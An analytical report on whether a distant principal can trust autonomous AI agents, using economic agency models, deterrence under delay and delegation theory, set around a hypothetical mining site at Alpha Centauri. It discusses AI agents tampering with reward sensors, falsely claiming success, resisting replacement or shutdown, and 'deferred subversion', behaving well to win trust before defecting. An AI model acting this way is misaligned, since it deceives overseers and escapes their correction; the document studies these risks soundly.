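# Can a Distant Principal Trust the Autonomous Agents It Creates?

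## The problem: agents that act where their maker cannot intervene

When one party hands a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Shareholders are principals and managers are their agents, as are voters and the people they elect. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal and may have aims of its own, so the outcome can fall short of what the principal wanted. This shortfall is usually called agency loss.

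The agents in this report are software, or machines that run on it, that a person, an organisation or another AI system sends out to work on its behalf. Some will create or direct other agents, which makes them principals and the agents under them sub-agents. The hard case is an equally autonomous agent, one that can plan, act and delegate as well as its principal can, so that the principal cannot predict each move. Such an agent is loyal if it acts for the principal's goals even when the principal cannot see what it does or respond.

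Economists attribute much of the problem to unequal information. Hidden action (or moral hazard) is conduct the principal cannot observe. A hidden type is a trait of the agent, such as its real goal, that the principal cannot observe before delegating the task; the resulting problem is called adverse selection. LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The paper stresses that if both sides have the same information, a principal can in theory write a contract that gets good work from an agent with quite different goals, but if they don't, even an agent with exactly the right incentives can do something the principal would not have wanted.

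### Distance as delay

For this problem, distance is the time a principal needs to learn of an act and respond to it. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to reach Mars when the planets are closest and about 22 when they are farthest apart, the maximum McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculate for a crewed mission in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*. Sending a question home and getting an answer takes at least twice as long. Roughly every 26 months, the Sun also comes between the two planets and disrupts the link, for two to three weeks under their assumptions. A relay spacecraft well ahead of or behind the Earth on its orbit could get a signal round the Sun, but would add about five minutes each way.

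Controllers at the European Space Agency keep two times for every event at Mars, when it happens and when its signal reaches Earth. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* puts the difference at over 13 minutes for the Curiosity rover's landing. Robitzski's *Space Robots Will Work for Decades in Alpha Centauri Before Humans* puts Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, 4.37 light years away. News from there would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a reply sent the same day would arrive about 8.7 years after the event.

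Inattention produces the same gap even when signals arrive almost instantly. If an agent runs on a server down the corridor and nobody reads its log between Friday evening and Monday morning, its principal takes more than eighty times as long to respond as a controller on Earth does to a rover on Mars.

As communication delay grows, more decisions fall to whoever is on the spot. During the day, more than 80 people on the ground stand ready to help a crew in low Earth orbit. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) describes how this support weakens as the round trip lengthens. The round-trip delay was about 3 seconds for Apollo. The 4 to 14 seconds expected for the Artemis missions to the Moon could already hinder controllers trying to catch a crew's mistake as it happens. At Mars, the crew has to take over diagnosing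 unforeseen faults, which is now almost entirely the ground's job. How well crews would do this is largely untested. None of the experiments that met the paper's criteria had looked at problem-solving with a 22-minute delay each way.

Mars rovers need less independence than their distance from Earth might suggest. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a rover has already acted on its last instruction by the time a new one arrives. Planners on Earth therefore plot a route as a string of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it ahead. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, plotted the waypoints for two drives of the Perseverance rover, of 210 and 246 metres. Before transmitting the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to JPL's *NASA’s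 Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A machine did the planning, but its principal could still inspect the whole plan before the rover carried out any of it. Such a check is feasible for a few hundred metres of ground that an orbiter has already photographed.

The other way to deal with delay is to wait. When the Sun blocks the link to Mars, operators typically put their robots there into a planned safe mode and pause operations. An agent at Alpha Centauri that asked home for instructions about ten surprises, one after another, would spend 87 years idle. Steve Chien and Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whose work Robitzski reports, therefore expect a spacecraft there to operate by itself "for years, even decades".

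### A site at Alpha Centauri

Suppose a principal on Earth sends an agent 4.4 light years to Alpha Centauri to build and run an industrial site, such as one that mines asteroids and refines the metal, and to make whatever helpers it needs there. The idea of helpers has some precedent, at least as a design. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a probe, from a paper by Hein and Baxter, that would steer itself into orbit in the same system, then release subprobes and coordinate their communications.

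Suppose the workforce at the site doubles every year. The agent builds its first helper with a flaw and reports the design to Earth that day. The principal spots the flaw and replies as soon as the report arrives. By the time the correction reaches the site, there are more than four hundred helpers, and if each new one copies the first, they all have the flaw. The correction will also be out of date, because the principal wrote it knowing only how the site stood at the start. Everything the principal knows comes from the agent's own reports, which makes this a nearly pure case of hidden action.

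### Only as loyal as its code

Family back home, gratitude to a patron, or fear of execution can keep a human deputy loyal without supervision. The philosopher Russell Hardin based his account of trustworthiness on a tie of this sort. In his view, trustworthy people take the other side's interests into their own because they want the relationship to last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* objects that someone with that motive need only serve the interests whose neglect the other side would notice, and a distant principal notices less.

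An artificial agent need not have relatives, gratitude or fear. Its behavior depends on its program or its trained weights (numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training) and on the inputs it receives. Designers who want something that works like gratitude have to build it in, and it may not work as they hoped.

LaCroix also observes that people's values conflict to some degree from the start, whereas an artificial agent has no inherent values and so nothing initially sets it against its principal. Conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. This is partly reassuring, since there is no existing hostility to overcome. But the agent also has no fellow feeling to lead it to correct course when the specification turns out to be wrong, and at Alpha Centauri nobody else will correct it in time.

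LaCroix also writes that the agent's values are programmed, a description that fits some systems better than others. If a controller was written line by line, an engineer who wonders why it opened a valve can find the line that opens the valve when tank pressure passes a limit. (Large programs still contain hidden mistakes, and the compiler that turns readable source into machine code can insert behaviour the source doesn't show.) To train a system instead, developers choose a network, data and a way of scoring the network's behaviour, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the scores are good. The goal isn't written in any line of code. Researchers can identify some of what happens inside such a network, but they cannot read the weights as they would read a program.

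Suppose the principal's developers on Earth trained the site agent by rewarding high readings on the sensor that weighs refined metal. The resulting agent might aim to produce metal, or it might aim only for high readings. As long as someone on Earth keeps the sensor accurate, both kinds of agent behave alike and pass their tests. Their behavior diverges once the agent can tamper with the sensor unobserved. The developers chose every training example and kept every log, but they still don't know which kind they have launched.

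For a task like controlling a valve, a principal should insist on a program it can read. But nobody has written by hand a program that can handle the surprises of an unexplored star system as well as a person could. The systems that now plan over long periods are produced by training, so for now a principal that wants an agent as autonomous as a person has to accept one it cannot fully read.

### Four ways to fail a principal

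In the sensor case, the agent's goal was wrong from the start. This can happen because the instruction was wrong, if "maximise tonnage" was not quite what the principal meant, or because training gave the agent a goal that differed from the instruction. Either way, the flaw is present at launch, so tests on Earth could in principle find it. Economists call this kind of flaw a hidden type.

An agent's goal can also change after launch, which is called goal drift. The agent may retrain itself on local ores that its makers never saw, rewrite part of its own software, or suffer damage, and any of these could shift what it pursues. This can happen even if the tests before launch were perfect and the agent passed them fairly, because the tests covered only the agent as it was when it left Earth. After thirty years of changes, the agent running the site may have a different goal.

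An agent can also be captured, meaning that somebody else takes control of it or sends it orders that seem to come from home. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question posted on a Stack Exchange forum, raises the problem of how a ruler and its distant deputies can know that a message is genuine, even if the deputies are trustworthy. The post suggests that encryption can deal with much of the forgery, but an enemy can still jam the signal, and the deputy must then decide alone. Obedience makes capture worse, because the more readily an agent follows orders from Earth, the more an enemy can do with a stolen key.

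The last failure can happen without a flawed goal or an enemy. The agent wants what the principal wants but judges differently because one has information the other lacks. According to the same forum post, this would happen even among exact copies, since each acts on what its own sensors show. Imagine that principal and agent both want to avoid disturbing any place that might harbour life. From a faint spectrum, the principal on Earth concludes that one icy moon is suspect. The agent has drilled there, found nothing, and started to build. It may well be right, and its better view of local conditions is much of the reason for sending it, but it may also have drilled in the wrong place. At such a distance, the two can't settle the disagreement with a quick conversation.

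From Earth these failures are hard to tell apart. Suppose a report arrives that the smelter now stands on a different moon and that there are twice as many helpers as the plan allowed. The cause could be a bad goal, drift, a forged order, or a sensible response to unforeseen conditions. The remedies also conflict. A principal that suspects a bad goal will want tighter limits and a way to overrule the agent from home, but a forger would exploit these controls, and they would stop a loyal agent from using its better judgement.

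### Assurance and trust

A principal can rely on an agent because of assurance or trust. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994), distinguishes the two in dealings between people. Assurance is the perception that the other side's incentives will lead it to cooperate, while trust is "a cognitive bias" in evaluating incomplete information about a partner. The Yamagishis hypothesized that people in committed relationships can do without much trust, because the relationship assures cooperation, and that trust helps people leave such relationships when there are better opportunities outside. A survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans supported most of their predictions. The Americans trusted people in general more, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing through personal relations.

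Incentives are one of several mechanisms that can constrain a machine. Others include a tank with too little fuel to leave the system and a proof that the control program never opens a certain valve. When these mechanisms succeed, they leave the agent no room to act otherwise. Trust means relying on an agent that still has that room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction, saying that we would have no need to trust others if there were a guarantee that they would come through, and that beyond some threshold, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them.

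Some philosophers would object to the word "trust" here. For Annette Baier, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, trust is something another party can betray, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring merely disappoints. Whether an artificial agent could betray anyone is an open question, but the principal can decide without answering it, because the site would be equally lost whether the agent betrayed the principal or merely malfunctioned.

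Distance makes assurance harder for two reasons. Monitoring and threats work slowly or not at all, so any mechanism meant to work at Alpha Centauri has to be in place at launch or travel with the agent. And the tighter the mechanism, the less the agent can do about things its makers did not foresee, though handling those was the reason for sending an equally autonomous agent. A principal can assure itself about the fuel tank and perhaps the valve, but it has to trust the agent with the choice of moon, the design of the four-hundredth helper and most of what happens over the following decades.

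Trust, as Yamagishi and Yamagishi define it, is an attitude, and a principal can hold it towards an agent that doesn't deserve it. The principal therefore needs reasons to trust the agent. We can look for these reasons in economic models of hidden conduct and of when to delegate, logical proofs, results on inspecting and copying code, the record of distant traders and spacecraft, experiments on language-model agents, and a large incident in July 2026. We can also look in the argument over whether an AI ruler would dare to expand if it could not trust its deputies.

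## Economic models: hidden conduct and late punishment

Economists call it hidden action when a mine owner cannot see how hard a digger works underground, and hidden type when a buyer cannot tell whether a used car is sound. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) use examples like these in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Their gold mine example includes numbers, so we can calculate how far a well-designed wage can substitute for supervision.

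### Paying for effort nobody can see

The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 worth of gold. The chance of the larger yield is 2/3 if the worker makes an effort and 1/3 if the worker shirks. Effort costs the worker the equivalent of $10. The owner sees the gold but not the effort.

Effort is a burden to the worker and earns nothing extra under a fixed wage, so the worker shirks. The owner then does best to pay the lowest possible wage, which is zero in this example, and makes $1,000 on average. If the worker made the effort, the mine would yield $1,500 on average.

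Suppose the owner instead pays a bonus, b, only when the mine yields $2,000. A worker who makes an effort expects 2b/3 − 10, and one who shirks expects b/3. Effort is worthwhile if

2b/3 − 10 ≥ b/3, which means b ≥ 30.

For a risk-neutral worker, who cares only about average pay, the smallest bonus that works is therefore three times the cost of effort, or $30. The owner pays it two times out of three, an average of $20, and keeps $1,480, a gain of $480. Rauba and colleagues put the bonus at $100 and the owner's profit at about $1,433, but a risk-neutral worker would need $100 only if effort cost about $33. Their conclusion that the owner gains by paying for results holds with either bonus.

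If the owner could watch the digging, $10 would buy the same effort. Because the digging is hidden, the owner pays the worker another $10 on average, which economists call an agency rent. The bonus has to equal the cost of effort divided by the amount by which effort raises the chance of success. If effort raised that chance by only 1/20, the bonus would have to be $200.

All this depends on the owner seeing the gold, but a principal on Earth has only the agent's reports. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models long-lived personal assistants and finds that if nobody verifies the outcome, an agent that gets a bonus for success does best to claim success every time, however small the bonus, so the principal would pay even when the agent failed.

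### A signal of loyalty

Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less. A principal choosing among agents with unknown goals faces a similar problem.

One remedy is a signal that is harder for the bad type to send than for the good type. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers pay more to applicants who have reached a certain level of education. This offer sorts applicants correctly even if the schooling teaches them nothing, provided that less able people find school sufficiently harder.

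Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, suggest a similar signal for an AI's goals. Being overruled by a human sets back a badly aligned machine's goals more than a well-aligned machine's, so a machine's willingness to ask for human input might show how well aligned it is. They also point out that a machine could cheat by asking often about matters on which it and the human agree and acting alone on the rest. At Alpha Centauri the signal would be weak even without cheating, because a reply takes 8.8 years and a loyal agent would hardly ever ask either.

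### Punishment that arrives late

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that offenders weigh their gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. Delay adds another term, because people usually count a distant loss for less than an immediate one. Let g be the agent's gain from defecting, p the chance of detection, L the size of the penalty and T the number of years before it falls. The yearly discount factor, d, is the weight the agent gives to a loss one year away, compared with the same loss today. The threat deters only if

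g ≤ p × d^T × L.

News of a defection at Alpha Centauri takes 4.4 years to reach Earth. If a force sets out the same day at half the speed of light, it needs another 8.8 years, which makes T 13.2. With d at 0.95, the agent counts the penalty at about half its size. If it also has an even chance of escaping detection, the penalty must be about four times the gain. A principal next door would need a penalty of twice the gain, so for a fairly patient agent the distance only doubles the requirement. For an impatient one it does far more:

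| Yearly discount factor | Weight of a penalty 13.2 years away | Penalty needed if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2 times the gain |
| 0.99 | 88% | 2.3 times |
| 0.95 | 51% | 3.9 times |
| 0.9 | 25% | 8 times |
| 0.8 | 5% | 38 times |

The principal may not have a penalty available that is four times the agent's gain. Suppose the agent wants the site's output for its own purposes, and the worst the principal can do is take the site away. If a loyal agent receives a share of a steady output, defecting gains it the rest but risks losing all of it. Under the formula, with d at 0.95 and p at 0.5, the agent does better by staying loyal only if its share is at least about three quarters, which leaves the principal with at most about a quarter of the output.

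An agent that does not discount the future (d = 1) gives a delayed punishment the same weight as an immediate one. But it can use the 13.2 years to arm or to leave. If its workforce doubles every year, the workforce will be more than 9,000 times larger when the force arrives, and the force will have set out with news of the site that was already 4.4 years old. The formula should therefore include the chance that the force finds and defeats the agent, which shrinks with every year of travel.

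Evidence from crime suggests that people differ widely in patience. American courts treat offenders as adults from the day they turn 18 and can then sentence them to longer terms, so patient people should offend noticeably less from that birthday on. Lee and McCrary's *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia* reports only a small response, which suggests that potential offenders are extremely impatient, short-sighted or both. But in a survey of 207 people for *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), discount rates had a cluster at zero and a long tail, so some respondents hardly discounted the future at all.

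An artificial agent's patience may depend partly on its designer. Su treats the discount factor as something a designer can raise by letting an agent keep its memory and identity from task to task, and treats replacing the agent as setting the factor to zero. A more patient agent gives more weight to late punishment, but it may also try harder to preserve itself, and it can behave well for decades while waiting for a better moment to defect.

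A principal could also try to raise the chance of detection. *Time and Punishment* (Davis, 1988) models offenders who are detected sooner if they offend more often. It shows that, in this model, raising the chance of detection is more likely to deter them than a comparable increase in penalties, whatever their attitude to risk. For the site, that favours spending on independent instruments rather than a larger fleet, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the instruments.

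Heavier penalties can even reduce detection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to two AI models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. If the solver gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 when the auditor catches it, checking a quarter of the answers is just enough to deter it. If the loss rises to 8, checking an eighth is enough, and the auditor checks less because each check reduces its reward. In equilibrium, the amount of cheating depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor gains 10 from a catch, loses 2 per check and loses nothing extra for false alarms, the solver cheats one time in five under either penalty.

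This equilibrium is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, their method reduced hallucinations (confident wrong answers) on programming tests by up to 52%. Such adjustments are easy during training on Earth, but an auditor at Alpha Centauri would have to base each one on results 4.4 years old, and it would take another 4.4 years to arrive.

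Parties who continue to need each other can cooperate despite delays. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who deal with each other indefinitely can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the theorem to games in which news of what others did arrives after a random lag. The players delay their responses until the news has probably reached everyone. But an agent that can build its own helpers and refine its own metal may soon need nothing from Earth. Merchants often had stronger leverage over distant agents, such as a bond posted in advance, but this works only if the agent has something to lose at home.

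### When the principal writes the agent's wants

In these models the agent already has its own wants, and the principal must take them as given. The makers of an artificial agent try to choose its wants. If they succeed completely, the agent gains nothing by defecting and the principal needs no penalty. If they fail, the principal doesn't know how much the agent would gain by defecting, and may not even know that it would gain anything, so the principal can't work out how large a penalty would deter it. Pay and penalties therefore matter less than they do with people, and specifying the goal and verifying the result matter more.

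Experiments with language models give some support to this. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their scores in difficult academic tests. Su ran two models on 60 tasks, 240 runs in all, and detected no effect from wording about incentives. A policy that gave the models more computing resources where needed raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

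Stated payoffs can still affect a model's choices. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let models either keep a small reward or pay to look up a danger facing a partner. When the partner's moves are fixed in advance, theory predicts that a self-interested player should start paying once its share of the team's reward reaches a threshold, which is 45% if looking costs 0.10. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted thresholds. Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but still paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so left it worse off. In a version where both players chose their moves, however, Fable 5 looked in 56% of episodes when looking cost nothing and in only 6% when it cost 0.15. A principal that had seen only one of these games would have misjudged how the model behaves in the other.

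The economic theory fits better when developers train an agent to maximise its pay. In an experiment in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal learned by trial and error what share to offer a trained agent that solved maths problems with one of two Llama models. After 3,000 rounds, the principal settled close to the share recommended in theory. But such an agent works for its share, so the principal would have to monitor it like any other employee.

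Training uses rewards and penalties, but unlike a wage, they work by changing the model's weights. When Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" to do something, they mean only that the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. Once the agent has left and is no longer being trained, a threat affects it only if training happened to give it goals that the punishment would set back.

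### Contracts with gaps

If the goal has to replace the wages and penalties used with people, the principal needs to specify it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this with writing a contract. The ideal would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts have gaps because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later.

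Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race.

Once a machine is being trained on an imperfect reward, it may score higher by doing things that hurt its designer, and the designer may gain from changes that lower its score. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it only pursues its stated reward at the designer's expense, and "strongly strategic" if it might also manipulate people or resist changes to its reward. Developers can often correct a weakly strategic system when they notice the problem, but at Alpha Centauri even that correction would arrive years late.

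For some contracts with people, economists' solution is to sell the business to the agent. The gold-mine worker could buy the mine for $1,490, keep all the gold and, after the $10 cost of effort, break even on average. The worker then has a full incentive to make the effort, so the owner no longer needs to watch. This works only if the worker is risk-neutral and has $1,490. For an AI, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say, the equivalent of selling the firm would be to give the machine the true human utility function. That is the specification problem again, so the comparison clarifies what the principal needs without providing a way to get it.

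A partial specification can itself cause harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for what a principal can measure draw effort away from what it cannot. In their example, a teacher who earns more when test scores rise spends less time on creative problem-solving, so it can be better to pay a flat salary. Similarly, a principal that wants an agent to collect metal without disturbing any possible life should be wary of rewarding tonnage heavily, because metal is much easier to measure than caution.

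People also fill gaps in contracts with common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from earlier AI research, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since the reward doesn't mention vases. A human mover with the same contract walks around the vase, knowing that a court or an employer would read an implied term into the contract. The mover may also fear a bad reputation or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms outside the reward. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the case. For example, people might not care about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

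A distant agent would have to take this ability with it. It might learn to predict what people on Earth would say about a vase, or about a moon with odd chemistry, and training on human writing could help. But the mover also faces consequences for ignoring the implied term. An agent at Alpha Centauri has no court or neighbours to answer to, so it has to care about what people would say as well as know it.

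### How much can a principal lose?

Hidden conduct cost the mine owner a rent of $10 out of $1,500. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that the large literature on agency would lead us to expect similarly modest losses from AI. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a gradual catastrophe. In Christiano's account, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, while the measures drift away from what people want. Influence-seeking systems spread until many fail together and people cannot recover control.

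Hanson took this to mean that agency rents and failures would grow so much as AI improves that people would end up worse off than without it. He wrote that nothing in the literature supports that. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely clever, and still find limited rents. He found it plausible that when agents do twice as much, their principals lose about twice as much to agency problems and still gain overall. He doubted, for example, that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would be worse off with cleverer ones.

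Christiano replied that his story doesn't need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich and influential enough to be powerful competitors to people. People's share of influence over the future would fall even as their wealth rose, and they could lose if it came to a conflict. Agency models measure what an agent extracts while doing its job, but not what it later does with the proceeds. In Christiano's view, the young monarch has the same trouble once a neighbouring king gets cleverer advisers, because the child has to hand over more and more decisions to keep up.

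Most of the models also exclude some disasters by assuming that the principal knows every act open to the agent. Suppose the gold-mine worker discovers that flooding the valley always exposes $2,000 worth of gold. Flooding costs the worker $10, the same as digging, but does $1 million of damage to the owner's other land. The contract doesn't forbid it because the owner has never thought of it. Under the bonus meant to encourage digging, the worker earns an average of $10 after costs by digging and $20 by flooding. Economists have had little reason to study cases like this, because the result follows immediately from what the principal doesn't know. Their models therefore can't show that a clever agent won't find such an act.

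Very few models have an agent that reasons better than its principal. Hanson responded that the few he knew of did not produce huge rents. Christiano answered that being cleverer works much like having more information, and economists already agree that an informed agent is harder to manage. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. A principal that has already sent its agent to another star cannot stop using it if the contract proves unenforceable, though people might stop using an AI assistant on a laptop for that reason.

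Hanson is right that the literature does not support the idea that cleverness alone makes agents ruinous. But the literature is weak evidence against catastrophe, because the typical model leaves out the unforeseen acts and failed enforcement that a catastrophe would involve. Hanson's list of factors that make agency harder closely fits the site. It includes actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, noisy information about results, impatience, agents that are hard to replace, and agents that can easily coordinate. It also includes threats of extreme outcomes, which the deterrence formula requires at long range.

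### Agents that manage agents

In some AI systems, a supervising model already divides a task among other models and combines their answers. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should treat such teams as principal-agent problems. The supervisor cannot see everything its sub-agents have read, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. It also cannot interpret their weights and may never see their reasoning. In experiments, models have also pursued goals that conflicted with their instructions, for instance when they learned that someone was about to replace them.

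AI researchers call it "covert subversion" when a model works against its principal in secret, and "deferred subversion" when it behaves well to win trust that it will exploit later. Rauba and colleagues regard these as new names for hidden action and hidden type. If they are right, developers can borrow tools that economists have studied for decades, such as audits, screening and reputation.

They answer several objections. The economist's rational agent may describe AI systems better than it describes people, who often fail to maximise anything, because developers train AI systems to optimise an objective. Even if better technology let a supervisor see everything, checking every step would take so much effort that there would be little point in delegating. They admit that it is unclear what would count as a "contract" with a language model, and suggest treating the model's public release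 as the moment of signing. At the site, these tools would work best between the agent and its helpers, since information passes between them almost at once. The tools would make the helpers serve the agent, which is good for Earth only if the agent is loyal.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt is more doubtful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) identifies problems with all three standard ways of controlling an agent when the agent is an AI. Incentives rely on self-interest, which an AI may not have. Developers could build it in, but an agent that valued its own money would have the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which incentives can't fix. An equally autonomous agent would have less of this problem, but in a new star system it is bound to face situations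 unlike any in its training.

Monitoring is difficult because AI agents act quickly and at scale, and people build them partly to outperform the humans who would check them. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same faults. An AI is easier to watch than a person in one respect, since its makers can have it keep detailed records and can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. Enforcement means ending the relationship, imposing legal penalties or damaging the agent's reputation. An AI may not care about fines, prison or disgrace, and a capable one might be able to stop its principal from switching it off.

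Kolt also considers sub-agents, which under the common law an agent can normally appoint only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents. The exception is an emergency in which the agent cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. That exception is narrow on Earth, but an agent at Alpha Centauri can never reach its principal in time, so the exception could cover almost any helper the agent wanted to build. The principal would therefore have to decide before launch which helpers the agent may build and whose orders they will follow.

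## When an imperfectly loyal agent is still worth sending

Economists use delegation models to study how much decision-making a principal should leave to an agent when the principal cannot use wages or penalties to keep the agent loyal. In these models, the agent's bias is the gap between its preferences and the principal's. The principal can make the decision itself with less information, or let the agent make a well-informed choice that is skewed toward the agent's own preferences.

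Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model both sides investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns what the projects would yield with probability E, and the agent with probability e. The principal's favourite project is worth B to it, and the agent's favourite is worth a fraction α of that on average. A principal with formal authority picks its favourite if it knows the yields. Otherwise it approves whatever a knowledgeable agent proposes, because a blind choice could turn out worse. Comparing this with full delegation, for given E and e, shows that formal authority is worth

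E × e × (1 − α) × B

to the principal. It matters only when both sides know the yields. Let B be 100, α 0.6 and e 0.9. Formal authority is then worth 18 to a principal that knows the yields half the time, and 0.36 to one that knows them one time in a hundred. A principal on Earth almost never knows present conditions at Alpha Centauri, so it could keep every formal right over the site and hardly ever have a good reason to use one.

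Formal authority also discourages initiative, because agents who expect a superior to overrule them make less effort to find things out. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an overloaded boss can encourage more initiative than an attentive one, and distance should have the same effect. An artificial agent may not need this encouragement, though, because its training determines how thoroughly it surveys a moon.

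The principal could ask the agent for advice, or keep a veto, instead of handing over the decision. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate than to ask a better-informed agent for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that the distortion in a biased agent's advice is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in the decisions it would make itself. They also point out that Dessein's main result assumes that both sides know the bias. If the conflict depends on something only the agent can see, either delegating or asking for advice may be better. A principal that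 cannot read its trained agent's goal is closer to this second case.

### Old news against a biased agent

A toy model can illustrate how to compare delay and bias on the same scale. Suppose the site has one setting, such as how much ore to process, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between the chosen setting and the best one. The best setting changes randomly with local conditions, with a variance of s² per year, so s is the size of a typical year's change.

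A machine that only carries out orders from Earth acts on news 8.8 years old. The variances of independent random steps add up, which makes the expected loss 8.8 s². An autonomous agent sees current conditions but always aims a distance b away from the best setting, so it loses b². Delegation wins if

b² < 8.8 s², which means b < 2.97 s.

The principal should therefore prefer the agent if its bias is less than about three typical years' worth of change. The same calculation works for other delays:

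| Where the decision is needed | Age of the news behind an order | Largest bias at which delegation wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 0.009 s |
| A server nobody checks over a weekend | 62 hours | 0.08 s |
| Alpha Centauri | 8.8 years | 3 s |
| A star 100 light years away | 200 years | 14 s |

The tolerable bias grows with the square root of the delay, so a less loyal agent can be worth using at a greater distance. At Alpha Centauri the tolerable bias is more than 300 times what it is at Mars. But bias is also harder to correct from far away. A controller who notices it in a Mars rover can correct it within the hour, while a principal with an agent at another star has to live with it for at least 8.8 years after it first shows, and permanently if the agent ignores the correction.

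"Worth using" here means better than remote control, which may be a low standard. If a perfectly run site would be worth 5 s² a year, an agent with a bias of 2.5 s loses 6.25 s², which is more than the site is worth. The principal would have done better to launch nothing, even though the agent easily beats orders from Earth.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that local conditions wander randomly. An ore deposit barely changes in 8.8 years, so a standing instruction would serve for it nearly as well as an agent at the site. The size of a workforce that doubles every year changes far more than the model allows. The agent may also misread local conditions, which adds to its loss, and its own aim may drift. If it starts with a bias of s and its aim then wanders with a variance of s²/4 a year, its expected loss passes 8.8 s² after about 31 years. The principal would then prefer a machine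 that takes orders, but would have none at the site.

If the principal doesn't know b either, it should compare 8.8 s² with the average of b². A small chance of a large bias can account for most of that average. For example, if the bias is s with probability 99% and 50 s with probability 1%, the average is about 26 s². That is more than 8.8 s², so the principal should not send the agent, even though it would almost certainly do well.

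### Alignment, accuracy and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) objects that classic delegation models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. In its model, the principal is uncertain about the agent's alignment, accuracy and reach. Alignment is how closely the agent's objectives match the principal's. Accuracy is how well calibrated its beliefs are (if they are well calibrated, things it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time). Reach is the set of acts available to it, which also determines the problems it will face.

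In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she opens it. Alternatively, Bob could decide for her after looking in another box, which rules out one of the three values. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, this information would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob values the contents at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. These mistakes reduce her average to 1.92, slightly less than she gets by deciding without his information.

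In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he can reach five boxes and she can reach only three. Each of them faces one of their boxes at random. Alice's boxes are worth an average of 0.67 to her if she leaves the losing one shut. Bob's two extra boxes are worth 2.5 and 5, which raises his average to 1.9. Alice would gain by sending Bob even if he kept a fee of less than 1.23. If the principal is on Earth and the boxes are at Alpha Centauri, only the agent can reach any of them.

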